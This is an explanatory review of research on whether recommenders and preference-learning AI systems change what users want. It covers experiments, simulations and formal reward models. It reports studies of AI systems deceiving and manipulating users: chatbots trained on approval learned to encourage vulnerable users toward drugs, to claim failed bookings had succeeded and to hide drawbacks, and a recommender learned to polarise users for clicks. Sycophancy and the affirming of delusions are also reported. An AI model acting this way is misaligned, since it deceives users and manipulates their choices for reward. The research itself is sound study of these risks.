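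Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the promoted group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a reminder. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night viewing, but it increased late-night viewing by 14.75% that week and total time on the app by 2.18%. Total use stayed around 1% higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

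Luo and colleagues argue that these viewers already had a taste for celebrity videos, although the figures alone might suggest that the clips had given them that taste, or a taste for staying up. In their account, the recommender had missed the existing taste because it rarely showed these viewers such videos, as happened to the first of the two identical viewers in the cutoff example. The campaign briefly lifted one celebrity clip over the cutoff, some viewers responded well, and the platform then showed them more videos of related kinds.

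To test this explanation, the researchers split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommendations played

A system that has updated its picture of a user will change what it recommends, while a user whose tastes have changed will play a larger share of some kinds of video they are offered. Gaming videos are a good example, because people who watched celebrity videos before the campaign also tended to watch games. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the promoted group played 8.8% more gaming videos than the others. But they were also offered 6.8% more, partly because they spent longer on the app, so the share they played was only about 1.9% higher (1.088 / 1.068). Most of the extra viewing therefore came from being offered more gaming videos.

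Across all 38 categories of video, the more closely a category was associated with celebrity content before the campaign, the more its share of recommendations rose. The share of recommendations that people played also rose in almost every category, but with no clear link to celebrities. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity culture, people should have become keener on celebrity-related videos in particular. Live broadcasts offer another check because the short-video recommender does not choose them, and users in the promoted group did not watch more of them.

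This is good evidence that the system changed, but it does not show that the users stayed the same. Users played more of what the app offered them, and Luo and colleagues can explain this only by supposing that the recommender also became better at picking videos within each category. They concede that people may instead have grown more attached to short videos in general. The share of recommendations that went to celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, compared with 3.9% for games, which is odd if the system had detected a hidden taste for celebrities. And people who were using the app more at two in the morning may have been in the mood for games and anime, which would also have changed what the system learned to offer them.

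The experiment still shows a weakness in any study that treats later engagement as a sign of changed tastes. A lasting rise in viewing can come from a change in the person or from the system relearning. In this case, the system's categorisation of users probably changed more than the users did. A platform could separate the two effects by freezing the recommender for a random group of users after the campaign. If their viewing stayed high even though the system had learned nothing new about them, the users themselves must have changed.

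### What simulations can add

Experiments on real platforms rarely run for more than a few months, and outsiders can seldom arrange them. Many researchers therefore simulate the loop, with invented users who choose items and a real recommendation algorithm that retrains on their choices. Simulations can cover years and vary one thing at a time. Researchers have used one to test a penalty on preference change.

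Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. At each step, a simulated customer either takes an item from the recommended list, with a probability called the adoption rate, or chooses without help. They found that the feedback loop made each customer's purchases more diverse but purchases as a whole less diverse, because customers increasingly bought the same popular items.

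A few months later, an overlapping team simulated music listening as well as shopping and came to a different conclusion about individuals (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*). When the researchers held the adoption rate fixed and followed the same people over time, individual diversity fell with every algorithm they tried. At the end of the simulations, people who relied more on recommendations could still appear to have more diverse habits, as in the earlier study.

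People who take many recommendations can have more diverse habits than people who take few, even while both groups' habits narrow. Suppose that over three years the heavy users fall from 60 to 45 on some scale of diversity, and the light users fall from 50 to 40. If we compared them only at the end, recommendations would seem to broaden people's habits, although both groups had narrowed theirs. In experiments on real people, comparing heavy and light users on a single day could therefore mislead researchers about how both groups are changing.

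The definition of diversity also needs care. The 2025 simulation uses the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly a customer's purchases are spread over the products they have bought. Someone who buys two products five times each scores 0, the most even score possible. Someone who buys ten products, one of them five times and the rest once each, scores about 0.26 and so counts as less diverse, despite having bought five times as many different products.

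Simulations can't show that recommenders change real people's wants, because the programmer decides how the simulated people choose. In both of these simulations, a customer who ignores the recommendations picks from a limited set of items. Of these, 40% are popular with everyone, 40% are ones the customer has often bought before, and 20% are new to them. The chance of picking an item rises with its utility V, which the researchers define as:

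V = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + noise

Here c is the customer's average number of purchases, G is their Gini coefficient, s is the item's popularity, and λ sets how much extra appeal rare items have. Because c is the same for every item, it has no effect on which one the customer picks, just as adding 5 to both rewards had no effect in the Bradley–Terry formula. Items differ only in their popularity and random noise. The formula has no term for liking cookery more than football. If two customers have the same G and the same items to choose from, each item has the same expected appeal to both, even if one cooks every evening and the other never does.

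Recommendations can still affect what these customers later choose for themselves. A recommended purchase makes the item more popular, which changes its utility for everyone, and adds it to the customer's own history, from which the program draws part of the next set. But the researchers wrote this influence into the program. Barlacchi and colleagues describe their rule for unaided choices as a structured null model, meaning a deliberately simple standard for comparison, and it serves that purpose well.

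The programmer of a simulation knows exactly what each simulated person wants, so researchers could also use simulations to test the methods they apply to real people. For example, they could simulate the bedtime campaign twice, once with fixed tastes and a recommender that learns, and once with changing tastes and a fixed recommender. If both versions produced the pattern that Luo and colleagues found across the 38 categories, that pattern would no longer count as evidence for either explanation.

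## Does a system that learns preferences gain by changing them?

A recommender can change people without gaining anything. In a 2023 experiment, X's algorithm shifted some users' opinions, but the experiment did not test whether those users then clicked more or became easier to predict. If neither happened, the shift was only a side effect. A system that learns preferences is more worrying if its score rises because people's preferences have changed, since training will then favour whatever changed them.

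Whether a system has an incentive to change people's preferences, whether it is able to, and whether it does so are separate questions that need separate evidence. It has an incentive if changing people would raise its score, and the ability if its actions can change them in that direction. For example, a video site might earn more if every viewer loved its cheapest programmes but have no way to make that happen. Whether a system acts on its incentive depends on what it learns in training, and only observation can settle that.

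### Letting the person change

Engineers often use a Markov decision process to model a system that acts repeatedly. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and a reward function gives the step a score. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error.

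The usual version has one fixed reward function, which amounts to assuming that people never change how they judge things. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped this assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world, such as which videos a site has available.
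- Θ, the person's possible evaluative states. Each one, θ, covers whatever affects how the person judges the system's actions, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in evaluative state θ gives to that step.

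The same person can now give the same action different scores at different times, so the designer has to decide which θ does the scoring. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning usually count clicks as they arrive, which leaves the scoring to the person as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call the total real-time reward:

R(step 1, θ₁) + R(step 2, θ₂) + … + R(step H, θ_H)

Here θ₁ is the person's evaluative state at step 1, and H is the optimisation horizon, the number of steps that count.

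People also change on their own, so the definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the course that θ would have taken if the system had done nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of evaluative states more or less likely than inaction would. If someone would have lost interest in football anyway, that change does not count as the system's influence. An incentive for influence exists if every highest-scoring policy influences the person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also compares a system with a baseline policy, to cap the system's influence.

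This definition of an incentive deliberately includes accidental influence. Suppose a system earns reward only for acting unpredictably. Its best policy is to act at random, and random recommendations may well change people, although the reward does not depend on those changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, offer a narrower test, which is whether the same training would have produced the same policy in a world where recommendations could not affect people's later preferences. If not, the system is exploiting its influence. The random system passes this test because it would act at random in either world.

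### When influence pays

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later exposure at +100. The original Bob scores doing nothing at +10. If the system stops showing conspiracy theories to the changed Bob, he scores that at −100 and then returns to his original views.

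Over H steps, constant exposure earns −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, and doing nothing earns 10H:

| Steps that count (H) | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, influencing Bob therefore scores higher than the other action, and no mixture of the two does better. The original Bob would have scored three exposures at −300 in total. The system gets +100 only because the changed Bob scores two of the three.

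The numbers alone do not show that this influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in an example where an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise, which she dislikes beforehand but welcomes once she has started.

Another of their examples is harder to defend. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one evaluative state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the other, which they enter after the first influence. In both states the person would rather the system did nothing. But influencing them twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, whereas doing nothing three times earns 15. The system gains because the changed person scores everything higher. A company that trains on star ratings could have the same problem if some of its users began rating more generously without being any better served.

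Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result, their Theorem 1. It applies under these conditions:

- The model is finite, and nothing in it happens by chance.
- The person has two possible evaluative states and starts in the first.
- The person moves to the second state only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and never moves back.
- After the change, some policy earns a higher long-run average of real-time reward than any policy could earn without the change.

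If all of these conditions hold, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough, because changing the person loses a fixed amount of reward, while the gain accumulates with every step.

Bob falls outside the theorem because he can change back, but his example shows how it works. Compared with doing nothing, the first exposure scores 110 lower and each later one scores 90 higher. If the changed Bob scored conspiracy theories at only 11, each later exposure would gain just 1, and influencing him would raise the total score over any horizon of at least 112 steps. At one recommendation a day, that is less than four months.

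The theorem does not show that real people meet its conditions. A taste may drift back if something outside the system sustains it, such as cooking for a family every evening, and a system that had to keep changing it might gain nothing on average. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which training may never find.

### Holding people to their first preferences

The trouble with Bob seems to come from letting the changed person do the scoring. An obvious remedy is to let the original person score every step:

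R(step 1, θ₁) + R(step 2, θ₁) + … + R(step H, θ₁)

Developers do something like this when they train a reward model once and then train a chatbot to score highly on it. The remedy works if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. Three exposures now give a total reward of −300, so the system doesn't show him any.

But suppose the system learns Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist. It will value every exposure to conspiracy theories at +100, whatever he thinks later. If Bob reads a good rebuttal and changes his mind, the system will still count conspiracy theories as a benefit to him and show them until he believes them again. This is reward lock-in, a system's tendency to hold people to the preferences they had when it learned them.

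Updating the preference model may not help. If the company asks Bob again after the system has returned him to his earlier preferences, he will give the same answers as before. The company would conclude that his tastes were settled, and retraining would leave the model unchanged. In Vesterinen's terms, this is congruent feedback, because the system keeps Bob matching its description of him.

On the narrower test, lock-in is a side effect. A system that scores by Bob's initial preferences would show him the same content even if nothing could change his mind. It gains nothing from his return to conspiracy theories, but it still causes it. Removing the incentive to change people therefore doesn't ensure that they can change freely.

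Scoring by initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. The system encourages him because he initially puts a high value on being a poet. Once he becomes one, he scores every step at −10. Carroll and colleagues also compare six other ways of scoring and find drawbacks in all of them.

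### Why a short horizon is not enough

Keeping a system's horizon short does not always make it safe. In Bob's case, the system gained nothing from influence when only one or two steps counted. But in Carroll and colleagues' version of the clickbait problem, a site can show a reader ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better response at first, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with the site, and later recommendations do worse. A system that counted only the first response would therefore choose clickbait.

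Suppose a trusting reader scores news at 5 and clickbait at 8, but seeing clickbait disillusions the reader, who then scores everything at 2. A system that looks one step ahead compares 8 with 5 and shows clickbait. Over ten steps, this scores 8 + 9 × 2 = 26, while showing only news would score 50. A system that looks two steps ahead compares showing clickbait now, for a total of 8 + 2 = 10, with showing news now and clickbait next, for a total of 5 + 8 = 13. It shows news, and because it makes the same comparison at every later step, it keeps doing so.

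A short horizon can thus leave out losses that influence causes later. A longer one includes them, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But no single horizon removes every incentive to influence people, because a longer one also gives a system time for slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addictive habits, and for later gains to outweigh an early loss.

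Engineers can also misjudge the horizon they are using. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube in 2016 chose videos by how much watching they were likely to lead to over a whole session. That total depends on the recommendations that come later in the session, so each time the company deploys the system, records what happens and retrains it, the company improves the policy for the whole session. This happens even though the system seems not to plan, since it only picks the video with the best prediction. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that full reinforcement learning would find. The real horizon is then the period that the metric covers, which for user retention could be months. Real predictions are less accurate, and users change in the meantime, so nobody knows how close actual recommenders come to that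 policy.

### Do learning systems find the incentive?

An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would tend to pick up that behaviour, and pursued if the learner does so. Engineers often rely on incentives staying hidden, and Krueger and colleagues tested how easily a change in the training method could reveal them.

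One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current move, but it lowers the reward on the next move by one point. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the learners to count only the current reward, so the learners should have defected. A learner that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve its future situation, as the system did with Bob.

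Simple learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these learners cooperated, especially in large populations. Those that happened to cooperate scored better, so the procedure copied them, even though nobody had rewarded any learner for looking ahead. Q-learning, a standard method, also failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time without any such selection.

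Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender. They programmed users to become more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top, so some drift was certain. Users' interests changed faster and further under population-based training than under ordinary training. Among learners with accuracy above 60%, this difference remained when accuracy was the same. They also tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the recommender.

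The same logic could apply when a company tests several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the highest engagement. If the tests last long enough for users to change, the company may pick the version that changed them, even though no version plans ahead.

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave a simulated recommender a more explicit opportunity to change users' preferences. It showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. Drawing on research into polarisation, they programmed left-wing and right-wing users to become keener on their own side's posts after seeing the other side's. They trained the recommender on five simulated users with different leanings.

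With left-wing users, the learned policy used roughly the first quarter of the posts to identify the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user did not react to opposing posts, and the policy showed that user centrist ones. This contrast is good evidence that the learner was exploiting its influence. The policy also used the same strategy with users it had not been trained on.

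The learner gained surprisingly little from manipulation. The most left-wing of the five users started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post, so 30 such posts would have earned about 12 clicks without any manipulation. Even if that user had reached the simulation's 75% cap by halfway, the learned strategy would have earned only about 14 clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple policy that recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with the most successful source. It earned a similar reward, yet repeated training runs kept producing the manipulative strategy, so a small advantage was evidently enough to favour it.

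Both studies show that learning systems can find an incentive to change people. But like the simulations of shopping and music, they can't show that a real recommender is able to do so.

### Language models trained for thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. In each round the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on the results.

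In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Some rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them, even when they made up only 2% of users. It behaved appropriately with the other 98%, using clues in users' background descriptions to tell the two groups apart. At first these descriptions implied that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot also targeted susceptible users when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

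This behaviour was hard to detect and remove. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted 2% of users. Mixing in safety examples helped little, even when they made up to three-quarters of the training data. In another setting, a booking tool kept failing and the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false confirmations stopped, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking.

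Most of this is not preference change. The chatbot therapist earned approval by telling certain users what they already wanted to hear. It had learned to sort people and treat them differently, but its score did not depend on their preferences changing.

The setting closest to Bob's case involved simulated users who were undecided about something like trying a cigarette. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which improved their later ratings of the chatbot. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. Its score rose because it had changed what users did. But the researchers had built the good experience and the higher ratings into the simulation, and they call this setup unrealistic.

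These conversations were also too short to test Theorem 1's claim about long horizons. Most lasted one or two turns, and trials of up to ten steps did not significantly increase the harm. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so better training methods might give a different result.

Evidence from real people is more limited. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. Beliefs are part of θ, so this counts as influence in the formal sense, but it does not show that anyone's goals changed.

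Small changes in wording can also change the preferences people state. In an experiment reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared routes for a vehicle. When researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path do you prefer to start with?", the answers shifted significantly, but towards a different choice model from the one the researchers had meant to encourage. The researchers chose this wording themselves, and no system had learned to use it.

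### Flattery in deployed assistants

Companies have since released chatbots with a milder form of the same behaviour. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, notes that OpenAI has rolled back updates that made its models overly flattering. The paper attributes the flattery to training on short-term approval. Preference data do seem to reward flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of comparisons collected by Anthropic, which found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also cites a study in which 11 models, in 48% of moral conflicts, sided with whichever party the user represented.

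A model may have an incentive to flatter and still flatter for another reason. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked flattery through every saved stage of training in fully open models and found that it arose mainly while the models were learning to predict text and then to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Earlier work had also found flattery in models at the text-prediction stage, though a later attempt to repeat this with OpenAI's models failed. A model that flatters only because it imitates flattering text is not exploiting its influence on anyone, but imitation and incentive could both play a part, since raters may reward a habit that models have already picked up from text.

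Flattery also works on people whose preferences have not changed. For a deployed assistant to gain by changing preferences, its users would have to start wanting something different, such as more agreement, and give higher ratings as a result. Training would then have to reinforce the behaviour that changed them. The studies of flattery measure what models say, so they cannot test this.

The most troubling reports from real use concern delusions. *Position* describes conversations in which frightened or uncertain users discussed strange ideas and the chatbot kept affirming them. The users' families thought its supportive language had become part of the evidence for the delusion. The users' beliefs probably changed during these conversations, but the reports cannot show how these people would have fared without the chatbot, or whether their growing conviction led to better ratings for it.

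## Can a value learner's categories become self-fulfilling?

Some newer reward models sort users into types so that each person gets answers suited to their inferred type, whereas a chatbot can flatter everyone alike without sorting them. Someone assigned the wrong type might correct the model, put up with the error or come to fit the type. It is easy to show how a wrong type can persist, and experiments have shifted people's stated preferences towards an algorithm's assumptions. But the evidence does not show that anyone came to want what a value learner had wrongly inferred they wanted.

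### Reward models with types of user

An ordinary reward model treats everyone as a typical rater, so if some users want detailed answers and others want concise ones, it suits neither group. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) ask a new user to make a few comparisons. They summarise these as a short list of numbers that represents the user's hidden type, and their reward model scores each answer for that type.

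To test the method, the researchers used a dataset of scored answers to simulate two types of user. One type always preferred the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and the researchers kept only the pairs of answers on which the two types disagreed. An ordinary reward model predicted 47% of the choices, no better than guessing, while the researchers' model predicted 76%. The simulated users' preferences were fixed, so the test could not show whether the method changes people.

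A mixture model is a simpler way to represent types. It assumes a fixed number of types and calculates

P(a preferred to b) = Σ w_k σ(r_k(a) − r_k(b))

Here w_k is the probability that the user is of type k, r_k(a) is the reward that type k gives to answer a, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The sum runs over all the types. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, use this formula and let the weights depend on the request as well. They prove that if people do fall into such groups, a model with one reward per answer will always make some avoidable error, however large the model is. But how many kinds of people the model finds is partly a design decision, because engineers choose the number of types in advance and the training method discourages any one type from dominating.

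*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) gives weights a different meaning by describing each user as a blend of prototypes. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then mean that the user is half one prototype and half another, whereas in the mixture formula they mean that the user belongs wholly to one of two types, each equally likely. Observing more of the user's choices should push the mixture's weights towards 0 or 1, but a blend's weights can stay at 0.5 permanently.

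One comparison per person cannot reveal which types of people exist, because two opposing camps can produce the same percentages as a population in which everyone wavers. *MoPLEx* (2026) describes a general pattern in which short rankings fail to identify a mixture. Several choices from each person help. Suppose people choose the shorter of two answers 55% of the time overall. If half of them choose it 80% of the time and the other half 30%, then 36.5% of people will choose it twice in a row, compared with about 30% if everyone has the same 55% chance of choosing it.

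Later models keep the idea of a hidden type. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a population of human types, each with an "intrinsic" reward function. This rules out looping effects, because an intrinsic reward function does not depend on how the system treats the person.

### What two choices can do

Suppose that type A picks the short answer 80% of the time and type B picks it 30% of the time. In terms of rewards, the short answer scores 1.39 more than the long one for type A and 0.85 less for type B. A new user is equally likely to be either type, and picks a short answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user is type A becomes

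(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

After a second short choice it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) = 0.88.

Shen and colleagues update their weights with a rule that has a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the update is Bayes' rule. At 0.5, it counts every choice twice, so a single short choice is enough to reach a weight of 0.88. An engineer who lowers the temperature to make the system adapt quickly can therefore cause it to categorise people on too little evidence.

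Among 1,000 new users, half of each type, about 365 would pick the short answer twice, 320 of type A and 45 of type B. If the system keeps offering both lengths, the 45 type B users can soon correct it, since two long choices would cut the probability that a user is type A from 0.88 to 0.37. But if the system offers only short answers from then on, they can't choose a long one.

Both types of user accept the only answer on offer, so an accepted answer is not evidence of the user's type, and the system should leave the probability of type A at 0.88. If it instead counts each accepted answer as another choice, it will put that probability above 0.9999 after ten of them, although the user has made only two real choices.

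People who fit neither type are most at risk from such a system. If someone picks the short answer 56% of the time, their choices will, on average, support types A and B equally. But about half of such people will make the same choice the first two times, and the model will then be at least 88% confident that they are one type or the other. The system will treat them as that type even though they were classified by chance.

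Several methods try to track this uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) represents each user as a range of possible preferences instead of a single point. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the inferred type less influence when the evidence for it is weak. Both should make overconfidence less likely, but a system can be properly uncertain and still never test its guess. At 0.88, the model in the example predicts a 74% chance that the user would pick the short answer. If it always sends the answer it predicts the user is more likely to pick, it will only send short ones.

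Asking the user is a better remedy. Poddar and colleagues' method can choose the comparisons that would reveal most about a user's type, and in simulated robot tasks this achieved the same performance with half as many questions. However, they ask these questions before personalisation begins. If a system kept deciding whether to ask, each question would also seem less and less informative. In the example, comparing a short and a long answer would provide less than half as much information at 0.88 as at the start. To catch its mistakes, the system would need to keep asking questions even when they seemed not worthwhile.

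### Three outcomes that look alike

The record for one of the 45 type B users might show a year of short answers and no complaints. This could have happened in three ways.

The system may never have tested the category. The user still wants long answers and would choose them if the system offered any.

The user's behaviour may have come to fit the category. Perhaps they now take difficult questions to a colleague and ask the chatbot only things that need a sentence or two. If it offered both a short and a long answer, they would usually pick the short one, even though they like detail as much as ever.

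Or the user may have come to want short answers and would now choose them from any source. The table below gives illustrative rates of choosing the short answer.

| What happened | When the chatbot offers both lengths | When the person chooses without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The system never tested the category | 30% | 30% |
| Behaviour came to fit | 80% | 30% |
| Wants came to fit | 80% | 80% |

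In the earlier example of two identical viewers, the site's category described what people picked, so a change in behaviour was enough to make it true. A value learner's category is supposed to describe what someone wants, so it becomes fully self-fulfilling only if the system's treatment of the person changes their wants to fit it.

If a system never tests the category it assigns to a person, that category could change what the person wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system may make people so comfortable with their current values that they never consider alternatives, though it argues this rather than measuring it. Such an effect resembles reward lock-in, except that the person cooperates. The same process might also make people comfortable with a system's wrong guess about their values.

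### Getting people to fit the formula

The clearest evidence that behaviour can move to fit an algorithm comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The researchers taught participants a scoring system for a delivery vehicle, in which each move costs a point, a coin earns a point and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. A choice model for these comparisons might assume that people prefer the route that collects more points, or the one that departs less from the best possible driving, which the researchers call having less regret. They tried to make people's answers fit one assumption or the other in three ways:

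- **Showing the figures.** They displayed each route's points or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. Among 124 people, including a control group that saw neither figure, answers moved clearly towards whichever assumption the display matched.
- **Training.** They taught people to calculate one of the figures and use it to choose. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training worked. When people then judged routes in a new game about a spaceship, only the training in points still had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out.
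- **Changing the question.** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect in the same experiment, which had nine people per group.

In most cases, an algorithm trained on the influenced answers also drove better. The researchers therefore present the interventions as a way to improve training data, not to change what people want. The study held wants constant by teaching everyone the same scoring system, and the interventions changed only how people used it to compare routes. The study did not measure whether people's wants had changed.

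This is a nearly pure case of behaviour changing to fit a model, though the model describes how people choose rather than a type of person. The risk for an engineer is similar. Someone who saw only the answers would find that the assumed formula fitted people well, and might conclude that people had always compared routes that way.

### When the answers change but the judge does not

Chatbot developers often repeat the training cycle, starting each time from comparisons of the latest chatbot's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, point out that this is performative prediction, because the reward model shapes the answers that developers use to train the next reward model. But a small change in rewards can greatly change how the best-scoring chatbot writes, so the usual guarantee that retraining will reach a stable model does not apply.

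They ran four cycles with small language models, using a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judges. The learned rewards came closer to the judge's with each cycle, though the gains shrank after the third. Some overoptimisation remained, as the chatbot still found answers that scored well on the learned reward but less well on the judge's. Keeping the comparisons from every cycle worked better than using only the latest ones. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) also notes that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise such loops.

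The judge in this experiment stayed the same, but the data changed because each new chatbot gave it different answers to compare. A company therefore cannot infer that its users have changed just because its ratings change from one cycle to the next. With human judges, the preferences themselves can also change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how language models learn from people's preferences while also influencing them. Keeping all the old comparisons would then steady the reward model partly by giving weight to preferences that people no longer have.

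### Labels and profiles

Language models also apply explicit categories. In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) gave three language models lists of 25 films or songs that real users had liked and asked for recommendations. They then repeated the request with the same lists and one added sentence, such as "The user's profile: gender is female." The added sentence contained no instruction.

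Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a request, so the researchers also tried three rewordings that did not mention identity. These changed the lists a great deal, by 0.45 to 0.61 on a scale where 0 means identical lists. The identity sentence changed them by only 0.03 to 0.08 more than the rewordings did, but in all six combinations of model and dataset, the lists moved towards items that were more popular in the user's group than among people in general.

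Age or gender might carry useful information that 25 titles do not, in which case this shift would be good personalisation. One result counts mildly against that. When Gan and Dong moved group-typical items down the lists, the share of lists containing at least one item the user later liked rose from 84% to 88% on average, although another measure of ranking quality fell slightly. Both versions of the lists were made with the identity sentence, so the comparison does not show that the sentence itself did harm.

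Nobody in the study received the changed recommendations, so they could not have affected what users watched. If people had received them, some would probably have watched more of what was typical for their group. The group would then have looked more uniform in the next set of records, and the label more informative.

Personalised models also record things about users that the users never told them. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) finds that these make up nearly half of what a model records about a user. In a small test over several rounds of conversation, nine of twelve models kept adding inferred attributes at a steady rate, typically 5 to 15 per round. Some of these guesses may be right, but a profile that grows this fast will contain many categories that nobody has tested.

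Such profiles can affect how readily a model agrees with someone. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 requests each. The researchers then gave five models either the conversations or a short profile based on them, asked for advice on personal disputes, and measured how often the model found no fault with the person asking. Profiles increased this agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either profiles or conversations. Two models also became more agreeable when given invented conversations unrelated to the user, so the mere presence of earlier text explains some of the effect.

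Political explanations, by contrast, moved towards a participant's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly. According to participants, GPT 4.1 Mini did so for 71% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. This mirroring might help keep an accurate category accurate, but it is not evidence that people come to fit a false one.

More recent results differ on how far personalisation makes models agree with users. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models and found that user profiles consistently increased agreement and narrowed the range of responses. But *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models and found that the effect depends on the model's role. When given personal information, models acting as advisers challenged users' assumptions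 more, while models acting as social companions gave up their positions more easily. Models in both roles generally became more validating. A model can comfort someone and still challenge them, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

This work is relevant mainly because a narrower range of answers makes it less likely that anything will test the category, but it measures models, not their users. In Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that long-term users may end up in an echo chamber they cannot escape, but co-author Dana Calacci says researchers don't yet know the benefits or risks of long interactions with like-minded models. Even if users and chatbots came to agree more, the users may not have changed their views. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) raises the possibility that personalisation makes models easier to sway as well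 as more persuasive.

### Resistance

People sometimes resist a category, as Hacking's examples and the listeners who hide songs from their music apps show. Chatbot users can resist more easily than most, because they can type "more detail, please". Whether this corrects the category depends on what the system learns from it. If the system treats the message as a choice of the long answer, the probability of type A falls from 0.88 to 0.67, then to 0.37 after a second message. If it treats each message as a one-off request, the user will have to keep asking. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) recommends giving people a way to correct inferred preferences, and not treating their agreement as evidence that an answer is true.

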